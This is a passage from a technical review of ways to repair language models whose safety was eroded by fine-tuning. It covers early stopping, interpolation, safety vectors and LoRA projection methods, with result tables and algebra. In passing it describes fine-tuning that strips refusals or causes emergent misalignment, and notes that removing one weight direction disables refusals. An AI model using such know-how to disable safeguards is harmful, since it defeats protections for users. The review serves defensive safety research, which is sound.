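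Stopping early did not always work. One Qwen3-235B run had learned only 75% of the task at its last safe checkpoint, and the Llama-3.1-70B run 87%. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, two runs became less truthful before they had learned much of the task (6% in one and nothing in the other). When the training data was reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of the skill. When the researchers used adversarial prompts, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model, so some of the misalignment was already there.

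"Safe" here means only that the test found no significant difference between the checkpoint and a model trained on secure code, which may itself have become somewhat worse than the aligned starting model. The researchers also chose each checkpoint with the same test they used to declare it safe, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

Zhang and colleagues give another reason for caution. They varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tune, looking for a run that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. The two findings may be compatible. A model can reach its full score on a coding test while its fit to the training data is still improving, and the misalignment may come with that last improvement. If so, stopping early works because the test doesn't depend on the last part of training, and it would weaken any skill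 that does.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give Schreiber and Goldstein access to checkpoints during training, so for GPT-4o they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance and lost 76.5% of its misalignment. This method prevents misalignment rather than repairing it, since the developer has to run the fine-tune again, but it needs no new data.

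Early stopping seems less promising for refusal loss. Farn and colleagues used the 500-step checkpoints of their medical models because later checkpoints did worse at the tasks. At eight examples per step, 500 steps is less than half of one pass through the data, yet the Llama model was already giving harmful answers to 30% of AdvBench prompts.

### Why a point on the line is not a checkpoint

It is tempting to think of interpolation as a way to rewind training without having saved any checkpoints. But the two methods give different models. Training consists of many small steps, and the update is their sum:

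Δθ = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T

A checkpoint after k steps contains only the steps δ₁ to δₖ, in full, while interpolation scales every step by a fraction a. They give the same weights only if all the steps point in the same direction, which they don't, because each step depends on where the previous ones have moved the model. Peng and colleagues had to project their checkpoints onto the line between the first and last weights before plotting them there.

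In a made-up example with two directions, training first moves the weights 3 units along a task direction, then 4 units along a harmful one, so the final update is (3, 4). Rolling back to the end of the first phase gives (3, 0), which keeps all of the skill and none of the harm. Interpolating with a = 0.5 gives (1.5, 2), which keeps half of each, so rolling back is better here. If both directions had grown together from the first step, no checkpoint would separate them. Interpolation might still work then if the harm has a threshold, like the edge of Peng and colleagues' basin, and the skill does not.

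Interpolation has done well in direct comparisons with stopping training early. Wortsman and colleagues found that no stopping point produced an image classifier as good as the best interpolated ones. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that averaging early and late weights combined the varied answers of early checkpoints with the accuracy of late ones on mathematics problems. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than either kind of checkpoint. Neither experiment measured misalignment. A developer who has saved checkpoints can combine the two methods by going back to the last checkpoint that passes the tests, then interpolating from it toward the aligned model.

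## Adding a safety vector to the weights

Interpolation shrinks every change that fine-tuning made, so it weakens the new skill as well as reducing the damage to safety. Developers add a safety vector to try to reverse only the damage. The vector is the difference between the weights of a safer and a less safe version of the same model, and developers add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned weights. The new skill should survive if the vector encodes little besides safety.

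### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that it is possible to add and subtract what a model has learned. They call the update from fine-tuning on one task a task vector, τ, and treat it as a separate object that anyone can add to a model with the same architecture, at a strength s chosen on held-out data:

θ_new = θ + s · τ

A positive s adds the ability and a negative s removes it. In one experiment, researchers trained a copy of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic internet comments until 57% of its output was toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut its toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%. Its perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments worked less well, with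 1.8% toxic output and a perplexity of 17.2. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the effect came from the task vector's direction rather than from disturbing the weights.

Safety vectors work in the same way: someone fine-tunes a copy of the model on the bad behaviour, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the model being repaired. How well this preserves other abilities depends on how much the vectors for different tasks interfere with one another. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different image tasks were nearly at right angles, except where the tasks were similar. This is weaker evidence against interference than it seems, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a model's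 behaviour isn't a linear function of its weights, so the sum of two vectors can have effects that neither has alone.

### How RESTA splits the update

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied task arithmetic to refusal loss. They call their method RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". It assumes that the update consists of two parts:

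Δθ = δ_task − λ · δ_safe

Here δ_task is the change the model needed to learn the task, δ_safe is the safety vector, and λ is how far fine-tuning pushed the model in the unsafe direction. The ideal fine-tuned model would have the weights θ + δ_task. The damaged model is that ideal minus λ times the safety vector, and the repair adds γ times the vector back:

θ_repaired = θ + δ_task − λ · δ_safe + γ · δ_safe = θ + δ_task − (λ − γ) · δ_safe

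The remaining error is (λ − γ) times the safety vector. If γ equals λ, the error is zero. A smaller γ leaves some of the damage, and a larger one overcorrects, perhaps until the model refuses too much. Nobody can observe λ directly, so the developer has to choose γ by testing.

Under the same assumption, interpolation with a fraction a gives

θ + a · δ_task − a · λ · δ_safe

Setting a = 0.5 halves both the damage and the task change, whereas RESTA leaves δ_task unchanged. In theory, this gives RESTA an advantage, but only if the damage lies along a single direction that the developer can find.

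### Where the vector comes from

Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated a safety vector by subtracting the weights of an unsafe copy of the aligned starting model from the weights of the model itself. They made the copy by fine-tuning the model on a small set of harmful questions with compliant answers. The copy stays about as capable and helpful as the original, so the difference should mainly reflect safety. Subtracting the weights from before safety training is the more obvious method, but the usual training methods reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, so that difference contains both. The researchers made one vector for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and used each for every task.

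The damage a safety vector can repair depends on how the copy was made unsafe. If the copy learned to comply with harmful requests, the vector restores refusals. It may do little for emergent misalignment, which Orgad and colleagues traced to a partly different set of weights, and Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only the loss of refusals. The vector also can't supply safety that the starting model never had, a point *Constitutional adapters* (2026) makes about RESTA and similar methods, which relocate alignment a model already has.

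The estimate will never be exact, and a little geometry shows what an error costs. Suppose the true safety vector and the estimate both have length 1, λ is 0.6 and γ is 0.5. With an exact estimate, the leftover error has length 0.1. Now suppose the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The leftover error is then

√(0.6² + 0.5² − 2 · 0.6 · 0.5 · 0.8) = √0.13 ≈ 0.36

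This error has two components, a remaining safety deficit of 0.2 and a sideways shift of 0.3 that is unrelated to safety and may damage the skill. Adjusting γ barely helps, because no value brings the total error below 0.36. Raising γ to 0.75 would remove the whole safety deficit but increase the sideways shift to 0.45. If the cosine were below about 0.42, adding the vector at γ = 0.5 would leave the weights further from the ideal than not adding it.

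### Results on Llama-2

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming, and school mathematics. They set γ to 0.5 for all five. Their main safety test was CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories that they wrote themselves. GPT-4 judged the responses.

The starting model gave unsafe answers to 2.18% of the questions. On average over the five datasets, LoRA fine-tuning raised this rate to 33.57%, and adding the safety vector lowered it to 13.22%. Full fine-tuning raised the rate to 22.16%, and the vector lowered it to 4.68%. The vector therefore removed 65% of the increase in the LoRA models and 87% in the fully fine-tuned ones.

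The next table shows what happened to three of the skills. The retained gains are calculated from Bhardwaj and colleagues' scores.

| Training and task | Task score: start / fine-tuned / repaired | Unsafe answers: fine-tuned / repaired | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, programming (HumanEval) | 11.59 / 15.85 / 14.63 | 46.4% / 20.9% | 71% |
| LoRA, mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.74 / 26.38 / 26.38 | 31.1% / 10.5% | 100% |
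| LoRA, Hindi (XNLI) | 35.62 / 41.49 / 40.64 | 21.2% / 6.2% | 86% |
| Full, programming (HumanEval) | 11.59 / 18.29 / 17.68 | 27.0% / 3.9% | 91% |
| Full, mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.74 / 31.39 / 31.84 | 12.9% / 1.8% | 105% |
| Full, Hindi (XNLI) | 35.62 / 43.17 / 42.97 | 8.0% / 1.3% | 97% |

The 71% for programming reflects a loss of only two problems. Of the 164 problems in HumanEval, the starting model solved 19, the fine-tuned model 26 and the repaired model 24.

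Bhardwaj and colleagues report that adding the vector lowered task scores by an average of 2.41% for the LoRA models and 0.47% for the fully fine-tuned models. These percentages are relative to the whole fine-tuned score, most of which the starting model could already achieve. Over the same five tasks, the LoRA models kept about 80% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the fully fine-tuned models kept about 99%.

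The vector might have improved safety more at a higher strength (γ). In the model trained on Chinese instructions, the task score stayed close to its fine-tuned level until γ reached 1, and by then the model was about as safe as the original Llama-2.

The main test is weakened by the fact that the harmful questions used to make the unsafe copy came from CATQA, but the vector also worked on HarmfulQA, whose topics don't overlap with CATQA's. Unsafe answers on HarmfulQA fell from 18.21% to 5.85% in the LoRA models and from 10.60% to 1.54% in the fully fine-tuned ones, almost matching the starting model's 1.53%. The vector worked less well in other languages. On a Chinese translation of CATQA, two LoRA models gave 55.13% unsafe answers before the repair and 37.78% after it, compared with 15.32% for the starting model, so the vector removed less than half of the increase from fine-tuning. All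 of these tests consist of harmful questions, so they can't show whether the repaired models had begun to refuse harmless ones.

### Dropping part of the update at random

RESTA has an optional extra step called DARE ("drop and rescale"), which Le Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023. It sets each entry of the fine-tuning update to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average size of the change the same. With p = 0.3, the value in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, about 30% of the entries become zero and the others grow by 43%. Yu and colleagues had found updates so redundant that a model could lose more than 90% of the entries and still perform well.

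Since the rescaling makes up for the dropped entries, there is little reason to expect DARE to remove damage by itself, and it hardly did. The LoRA models' average rate of unsafe answers on CATQA fell only from 33.57% to 31.50%, and the programming model's rate rose. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the zeroed entries leave more room for the safety vector to act. Adding DARE to the safety vector lowered the rate from 13.22% to 12.17% with LoRA and from 4.68% to 4.34% with full fine-tuning. On HarmfulQA, however, the fully fine-tuned models did slightly worse with DARE than without it. These differences are small enough that a developer could reasonably skip DARE.

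### Learning which changes to undo

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, objected that RESTA works only if the vector happens to match the damage. Their alternative, subspace-oriented model fusion, adds nothing from outside. It multiplies each entry of the update by its own number m between 0 and 1:

θ_repaired = θ + m ⊙ Δθ

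The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Where m is 0, the weight returns to its value in the aligned starting model, and where m is 1, it keeps its fine-tuned value. The formula therefore interpolates between the two models, with a separate fraction for each weight.

There are too many fractions to choose by hand, so Yi and colleagues trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Their method therefore needs corrective data and a training run, unlike simple interpolation. But the training can only remove parts of the update, so it can't add new behaviour as ordinary corrective training can.

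They compared the method with RESTA on two models they had aligned themselves. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, full fine-tuning raised the GSM8K score from 1.3 to 15.1. RESTA cut it to 2.9, keeping 12% of the gain, while the two versions of the mask left it at 15.2 and 15.5. On the Hindi task, RESTA kept 13% of the gain and the mask kept all of it. RESTA did not always do this much damage, and in the programming model it slightly raised the task score. Still, these results differ sharply from those for Llama-2, possibly because the same γ can be mild for one model and far too strong for another.

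Yi and colleagues measured safety by having GPT-3.5 Turbo compare each answer with one from the original unaligned model, so their scores (higher is better) are not comparable with rates of unsafe answers. On CATQA, a 7-billion-weight model scored 76 when aligned and 37 after LoRA fine-tuning. RESTA raised the score to 52, and the two masks raised it to 70 and 77. On another test set, BeaverTails, the aligned model scored 53 and the fine-tuned model scored 8. RESTA raised that to only 9, and the better mask raised it to 34. In the fully fine-tuned programming model, however, the masks scored 17 and 19 on CATQA, well below RESTA's 42.

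### Purer vectors

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tried to remove whatever the safety vector contains besides safety. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, argue that it also carries changes that suppress general ability. To show this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist attempts to get around its refusals. Its refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding the full change in weights from this training to another model would probably make that model worse at following instructions too. The experiment shows that a safety vector can carry such changes, but RESTA's may not, because it is computed using an unsafe copy of the model rather than extra safety training.

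Their remedy is to add only part of the vector:

θ_repaired = θ + Δθ + α · P · δ_safe

The matrix P keeps the part of the vector that lies along a few chosen directions and discards the rest. Zhou and colleagues find those directions by running the aligned model on 128 harmful requests, with refusals as the answers, and recording the output of each weight matrix. They then use a standard decomposition to rank directions by how much the outputs vary along them, and keep more directions in layers where the safety information seems more spread out.

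Adding the filtered version of the vector to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct again brought the refusal rate to 98%, but the IFEval score stayed at 81.9. The method also preserved skills the model had been taught. For instance, a version trained to sort news articles by topic classified 86% correctly before repair, 85% after this repair, and 69% after RESTA.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, change the way the unsafe copy learns. They replace the model during that training with a linear approximation around its aligned weights:

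f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ)ᵀ ∇f(x; θ)

Here f is the model's output for a text x, θ* is the weights of the copy, and ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. In this approximation, doubling a change in the weights doubles its effect, and the effects of two changes add up. Task arithmetic relies on both properties. An earlier paper on image models, *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), found that subtracting a task's vector removed the task more effectively from linearised models than from ordinary ones.

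The unsafe copy may be unnecessary. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from certain weight matrices permanently disables a model's refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes doing the reverse by writing the aligned starting model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights. This changes much less than adding a whole weight difference and requires no training.

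### Choosing the strength

Even a pure safety vector can do harm if it is added at the wrong strength. Wu and colleagues therefore use a formula to scale the vector to a tenth of the length of the fine-tuning update. They then weaken it further in each layer where its main directions overlap with those of the update.

They tried this on public models that other developers had built from Llama-3-8B. The medical model gave unsafe answers to 8.3% of harmful requests. Plain RESTA raised this to 23.3%, although it had cut the rate in a programming model from 80.2% to 2.0%. Their method lowered the medical model's rate to 0.9%, or to 0.2% when they edited only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. With the feed-forward edit, the model scored 0.738 on medical questions, compared with 0.737 before the repair. On the programming model, their method was slightly less effective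 than RESTA, leaving 4.6% unsafe answers.

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) implement many repair methods in a software library. They make their safety vector by training the aligned starting model further on human preferences and subtracting its original weights. Because the vector comes from this extra training, the repair can be too strong and overshoot the starting model's level of safety. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics refused 77.5% of harmful requests, compared with 80.3% for its starting model. After the repair, it refused 96.7%. These figures don't measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

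In a medical assistant built on Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning had lowered refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding the safety vector at a strength of 0.2 raised refusals to 72.0% and barely changed the score on a medical exam, from 50.6% to 50.0%. At full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. These are single runs, but a collapse that large is unlikely to be chance. Too much of a safety vector can evidently make a model less safe, because a model that has stopped working properly can't refuse reliably. A developer therefore has to raise the strength in small steps and check both refusals and the taught skill at each step.

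## Projecting LoRA updates onto a safety subspace

Projection removes part of the fine-tuning update and adds nothing to the model, whereas adding a safety vector requires the developer to find the right vector and strength. To use projection, the developer picks a safety subspace, a set of weight directions that supposedly carry safety behaviour, and keeps only the part of the update that lies inside it. The method works if most of the damage lies outside the subspace and much of the new skill lies inside it.

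### Projection in two dimensions

Suppose a model's weights can move in only two perpendicular directions, and safety training moved them along the first. An update of (4, 3) moves the weights 4 units along the safety direction and 3 units perpendicular to it. Projection removes the perpendicular part and leaves (4, 0). The cosine of the angle between the original and projected updates is 4/5, or 0.8, so most of this update already lay along the safety direction. An update of (1, 3) becomes (1, 0), with a cosine of only 0.32. The cosine measures how closely an update fits the subspace, regardless of the update's length.

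For a single direction v, the matrix that performs the projection is

P = vvᵀ / (vᵀv)

Projecting a second time changes nothing, because the first projection already removed the part outside the subspace. The length of v doesn't affect the result either, because it cancels out.

The cosine is the same whether an update moves forward or backward along the safety direction. An update of (−4, 3) becomes (−4, 0), again with a cosine of 0.8. But this update moves backward, so projection would keep the harmful part and discard the rest. RESTA assumes that the damage is this kind of backward step, whereas projection needs the damage to lie mostly in the part it discards.

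### How Safe LoRA edits an update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced the best-known version. For each weight matrix that LoRA has changed, the developer subtracts the pretrained weights from the aligned ones:

V = W_aligned − W_pretrained

The makers of most open models publish both sets of weights, so this step needs no data and no training. The developer then builds an operator C from V, multiplies the update by it, and compares the result with the original update:

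cosine = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖CΔW‖)

Here ΔW is the update to one matrix, the angle brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices, and ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The developer replaces ΔW with CΔW only if the cosine is below a threshold τ. Instead of using a threshold, the developer can edit a fixed number of matrices, choosing those with the lowest cosines.

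Since C(BA) = (CB)A, only one of the two LoRA matrices has to change, and the adapter keeps its size.

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided this difference because it mixes helpfulness with safety. Hsu and colleagues also tried a V computed from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, and got very similar harmfulness scores. However, they compared the two on a model trained only on harmful examples. The right repair for such a model is to remove nearly the whole update, so the comparison can't show which V would do less damage to a useful skill.

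### A projection that changes nothing

Hsu and colleagues give two formulas for the operator. The exact one is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This is the textbook formula for projecting onto the space that the columns of V span, and it does its job when V has more rows than columns. But the matrices they edited in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If a square V is invertible, the formula collapses:

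V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

When V is square and invertible, its columns span the whole space, so the exact operator is the identity matrix I and leaves every update unchanged. Every cosine then equals 1, and no matrix falls below the threshold. If a square V is not invertible, VᵀV isn't either, and the formula is undefined.

This follows from the algebra. The paper does not report it, and in its experiments the operator did change the model's behavior. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 4.66 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Editing the update with the exact operator lowered the score to 1.18, whereas the identity would have left it unchanged.

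The most likely explanation is numerical. If V is much larger in some directions than in others, the difference is even greater in VᵀV, and a computer may be unable to invert that matrix accurately. The resulting matrix can then be far from the identity. Software that ignores the smallest directions when computing the inverse would instead produce a true projection onto a smaller subspace. The paper doesn't show which of these happened.

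### What the fast version does

The second formula avoids the inverse:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Hsu and colleagues present a second operator as an approximation to the exact projection, but it behaves quite differently. It took 0.009 seconds to compute, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact operator, and gave a slightly better harmfulness score of 1.055.

Any matrix V stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure by how much. The fast operator multiplies the part of the update that lies along direction i by

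σᵢ² / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

A true projection multiplies each component of an update by either 1 or 0. For a V with singular values of 0.2 and 0.1, the approximate operator instead multiplies the two components by about 0.18 and 0.04, so the update (1, 3) becomes (0.18, 0.13). Applying the operator again shrinks it further, to (0.03, 0.01). The exact projection would have returned (1, 3) unchanged.

In this example the operator turned the update towards the direction in which V is larger, which is a mild form of what projection is meant to do. It also made the update 93% shorter. This shortening is unrelated to safety and depends on the size of V, so doubling V would double the length of the result.

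For a square matrix, the average factor over all directions equals the typical size (root mean square) of an entry in V. Instruction and safety training usually change each weight very little. If the typical change were 0.001, the average factor would also be 0.001, and an update without a strong preference for the largest directions of V would almost vanish. This shrinking doesn't affect which matrices the threshold selects, because the cosine ignores length. But the edit may nearly reset the selected matrices to the aligned starting model, in which case Safe LoRA would amount to interpolation with a near 0 in those matrices and a = 1 in the others.

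One way to test this reading is to shrink the update by the same amount without changing its direction and see whether that repairs the model just as well. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a size-matched control alongside a Safe LoRA-style projection.

Hsu and colleagues' results are consistent with an edit that deletes nearly the whole update. For the model trained on 100 harmful examples, they edited every LoRA matrix. The repaired model's harmfulness score was 1.055, against 1.058 for the aligned starting model, and it scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation, against 6.31. Both models answered 3.03% of harmful requests without refusing. Deleting the update would have given nearly the same scores. That is a fine outcome when the update contains only harm, but these results don't show whether the edit can remove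 harmful changes while keeping useful ones.

The method could still be useful if the cosine identifies the right matrices to reset. The important tests are therefore the ones in which Hsu and colleagues edited only some of the matrices.

### Results on a summarising task

One test of the method used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of dialogue summarisation mixed with 100 harmful examples. LoRA changed two attention matrices in each of the 32 layers, or 64 per model. With a threshold of 0.35, the method edited seven matrices in Llama-2, about 11%. It edited about 35% in Llama-3, and the paper attributes the difference to that model's weaker alignment.

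Safe LoRA was compared with two methods that add safety examples to the original training data. SafeInstr mixes in harmful requests with safe answers. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) does the same but ties the safe answers to a secret trigger phrase, which the developer then includes in the prompt whenever the model runs. Both methods resemble corrective training, except that the developer has to add the examples before fine-tuning starts.

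In the table, the summary score measures word overlap with a reference summary. The harmful-response rate is the share of Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions that the model answered without using any phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Retained gains are calculated from the summary scores.

| Model and method | Summary score | Harmful-response rate | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, aligned starting model | 34.0% | 3.0% | – |
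| Llama-2, fine-tuned | 50.7% | 45.5% | 100% |
| Llama-2, SafeInstr | 50.2% | 10.3% | 97% |
| Llama-2, BEA | 49.9% | 14.5% | 95% |
| Llama-2, Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 8.8% | 95% |
| Llama-3, aligned starting model | 28.7% | 6.4% | – |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned | 49.4% | 20.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3, SafeInstr | 48.9% | 8.5% | 98% |
| Llama-3, BEA | 50.0% | 10.9% | 103% |
| Llama-3, Safe LoRA | 49.0% | 10.3% | 98% |

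Safe LoRA removed 86% of the added harm in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3, and both models kept nearly all of the skill. This is much better than discarding the update, and better than any edit that weakened harm and skill equally. But Safe LoRA performed about the same as SafeInstr. They differed by about five answers out of 330 on Llama-2, and SafeInstr did slightly better on Llama-3. Safe LoRA's harmfulness score on Llama-2 was 1.297 and SafeInstr's was 1.32, a smaller gap than the lead of at least 0.1 over both rivals that Hsu and colleagues claim.

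SafeInstr achieved this with only ten safety examples. Hsu and colleagues used a tenth as many safety examples as harmful ones.

Hsu and colleagues again used only ten safety examples when they compared Safe LoRA with SafeInstr and BEA on Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca. Fine-tuning raised the harmful-response rate to 86.7%. Safe LoRA reduced it to 6.7%, while SafeInstr left it at 80.0% and BEA at 83.3%. But Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, so the safety examples made up 0.02% of the data. Hsu and colleagues themselves cite the inventors of SafeInstr as recommending 3%, or about 1,500 examples. The comparison shows that ten safety examples are too few for a dataset of this size, but not that projection works better than a sensible number of safety examples.

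The 86.7% is also misleading on its own. The fine-tuned model's average harmfulness score was only 2.25 out of 5, so many of the answers that contained no refusal phrase can't have been very harmful. Fine-tuning on Alpaca had also lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.31 to 5.06, so there was no gain for the repair to preserve. Safe LoRA brought the score partway back, to 5.62.

The runs that used the dialogue summaries without any harmful examples are a better guide for a developer with clean data. In Llama-2, this fine-tuning raised the harmful-response rate to 9.7%. Safe LoRA lowered it to 3.9%, and the summary score rose slightly, from 49.6% to 51.0%. In Llama-3, fine-tuning had done almost no damage to safety. Safe LoRA only changed the harmful-response rate from 7.3% to 7.0% and removed 7% of the gain from fine-tuning, so a developer would have done better not applying it to that model.

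Results on a Gemma model were weaker. Training on the mixed data raised its harmful-response rate from 2.1% to 93.3%. Safe LoRA reduced the rate to 32.4%, the lowest of the three methods, and kept 80% of the gain.

### Choosing how many matrices to edit

Safe LoRA needs no training data, but the developer has to decide how much of the update to edit. Hsu and colleagues edited 7, 18 and 34 matrices when 10%, 30% and 50% of the training data was harmful, respectively. After the repair, the harmful-response rate was between 9% and 12% in all three cases, down from as high as 81%. A developer who doesn't know the share of harmful examples would have to choose how much to edit by testing the model on harmful requests and on the fine-tuning task.

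The threshold doesn't carry over well between models. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, found that a threshold of 0.35 selected very few matrices and left their models practically unrepaired. They therefore used 0.5, the default in the released software, but this repaired only one of their two models. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) also starts from 0.5 and tries 1.0 on one model. No cosine can exceed 1, so at that setting the rule edits every matrix.

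Independent auditors are also sceptical. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, warn that a lower rate of bad behaviour on a test set can come from sampling noise or a loss of capability. *A Minimum Acceptance Standard for Safe Fine-Tuning Defense Evaluations* reports that a Safe LoRA-style recipe, run with the original projection code, did not pass an audit with four checks of this kind.

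### Merging the flagged layers with a safe model

If projection mostly deletes the flagged parts of an update, a developer might prefer to put something useful in their place. *SafeMERGE* takes over V, the fast operator and the cosine test from Safe LoRA, but changes what happens to a matrix that falls below the threshold:

ΔW_merged = α · ΔW_fine-tuned + (1 − α) · ΔW_safe

The safe update ΔW_safe comes from a second LoRA adapter, which the developer trains on harmful requests paired with safe answers. The researchers trained versions of this adapter on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples from a public dataset and kept the least harmful one. The developer can reuse the same safe adapter for every later fine-tune of the same starting model. Matrices that pass the test keep their fine-tuned update in full.

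The next table shows results for four models after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Unsafe answers are responses to harmful requests from the DirectHarm set that a separate safety model flagged. The last column shows results for SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The retained gains are calculated from the arithmetic scores.

| Model | Arithmetic score: start / fine-tuned / merged | Unsafe answers: start / fine-tuned / merged | Retained gain | Unsafe answers with SafeInstr |
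|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 / 27.4 / 27.0 | 5.0% / 27.8% / 7.5% | 91% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 / 78.2 / 78.5 | 11.3% / 28.3% / 8.8% | 106% | 12.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 / 70.1 / 72.9 | 18.2% / 25.3% / 8.2% | 124% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 / 77.0 / 78.4 | 14.2% / 22.1% / 10.1% | 106% | 12.5% |

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the merged models kept 98% to 113% of the gain, and their rates of unsafe answers were 8% to 11%. Safe LoRA preserved the skills about as well in these tests but removed less of the harm.

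Three of the four models in the table ended up safer than their aligned starting models. Removing parts of the update can hardly explain this, so the improvement must come largely from the safe adapter. SafeMERGE is therefore closer to corrective training than Safe LoRA is. It needs corrective data and a training run, but it applies the correction only to selected matrices. Choosing the least harmful of several adapters could also favour one that refuses too readily. The merged models did about as well as the fine-tuned ones on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, but neither test measures how often models refuse harmless requests.

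The researchers tested the selection rule by replacing the cosine with Euclidean distance. In Llama-3.1, this lowered the arithmetic score to 42.1, more than 30 points below the starting model, and 17.4% of answers were still unsafe. The choice of matrices therefore matters a great deal. However, Euclidean distance is a weak baseline because it grows with the length of an update. It tends to select the matrices that fine-tuning changed most, which may well be those that learned the task. Merging the same number of randomly chosen matrices would be a more demanding comparison.

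*SafeMERGE* explains a low cosine as a sign that an update is at right angles to the safety direction or opposed to it. The algebra supports only the first of these. For the fast operator, the top of the cosine formula equals

⟨ΔW, VVᵀΔW⟩ / ‖V‖ = ‖VᵀΔW‖² / ‖V‖

which can never be negative. An update that runs straight backward along the safety direction gets the same cosine as one that runs forward, as in the two-dimensional example. If fine-tuning ever undid safety training in such a direct way, the test would pass it as safe.

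### Weakening the rest of the update

CSULoRA, short for "closest safe update low-rank adaptation", edits the LoRA update without corrective data. Unlike Safe LoRA, it uses true projections and shrinks the parts of the update that may be unsafe by a calculated amount.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues start from the same difference V. They avoid the identity problem by keeping only its largest directions, enough to account for 95% of its energy (the sum of its squared entries). A weight matrix turns an input into an output, so they do this on both sides. The projector P_L covers the main output directions of V, and P_R covers the main input directions. Together they split the update into four parts:

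- P_L ΔW P_R lies inside the safety subspace on both sides.
- P_L ΔW (I − P_R) lies inside it on the output side only.
- (I − P_L) ΔW P_R lies inside it on the input side only.
- (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R) lies outside it on both sides.

The repair keeps the part inside both subspaces in full. It multiplies each of the other parts by

γ = 1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

where E is the energy of that part. The reference E_ref is the energy of the fully inside part plus 5% of the energy of the whole update. This formula is the solution to an optimisation problem that looks for the smallest change to the update while penalising energy outside the subspace. The more a distrusted part dominates the update, the more it shrinks.

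Two invented updates show the effect.

| Part of the update | Energy, first update | Fraction kept | Energy, second update | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside on both sides | 40% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Inside on the output side only | 20% | 69% | 15% | 40% |
| Inside on the input side only | 20% | 69% | 15% | 40% |
| Outside on both sides | 20% | 69% | 65% | 13% |

The first update keeps 83% of its length and the second only 33%. No part disappears completely, because the 5% term keeps γ at or above 1/21. The formula applies to every matrix, so the developer has no threshold to choose. After rescaling, the four parts may no longer fit into LoRA matrices of the original size, so a final step finds the closest update that fits.

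Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions, mixed with 1,000 unsafe examples. They measured instruction following with IFEval and safety with the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench.

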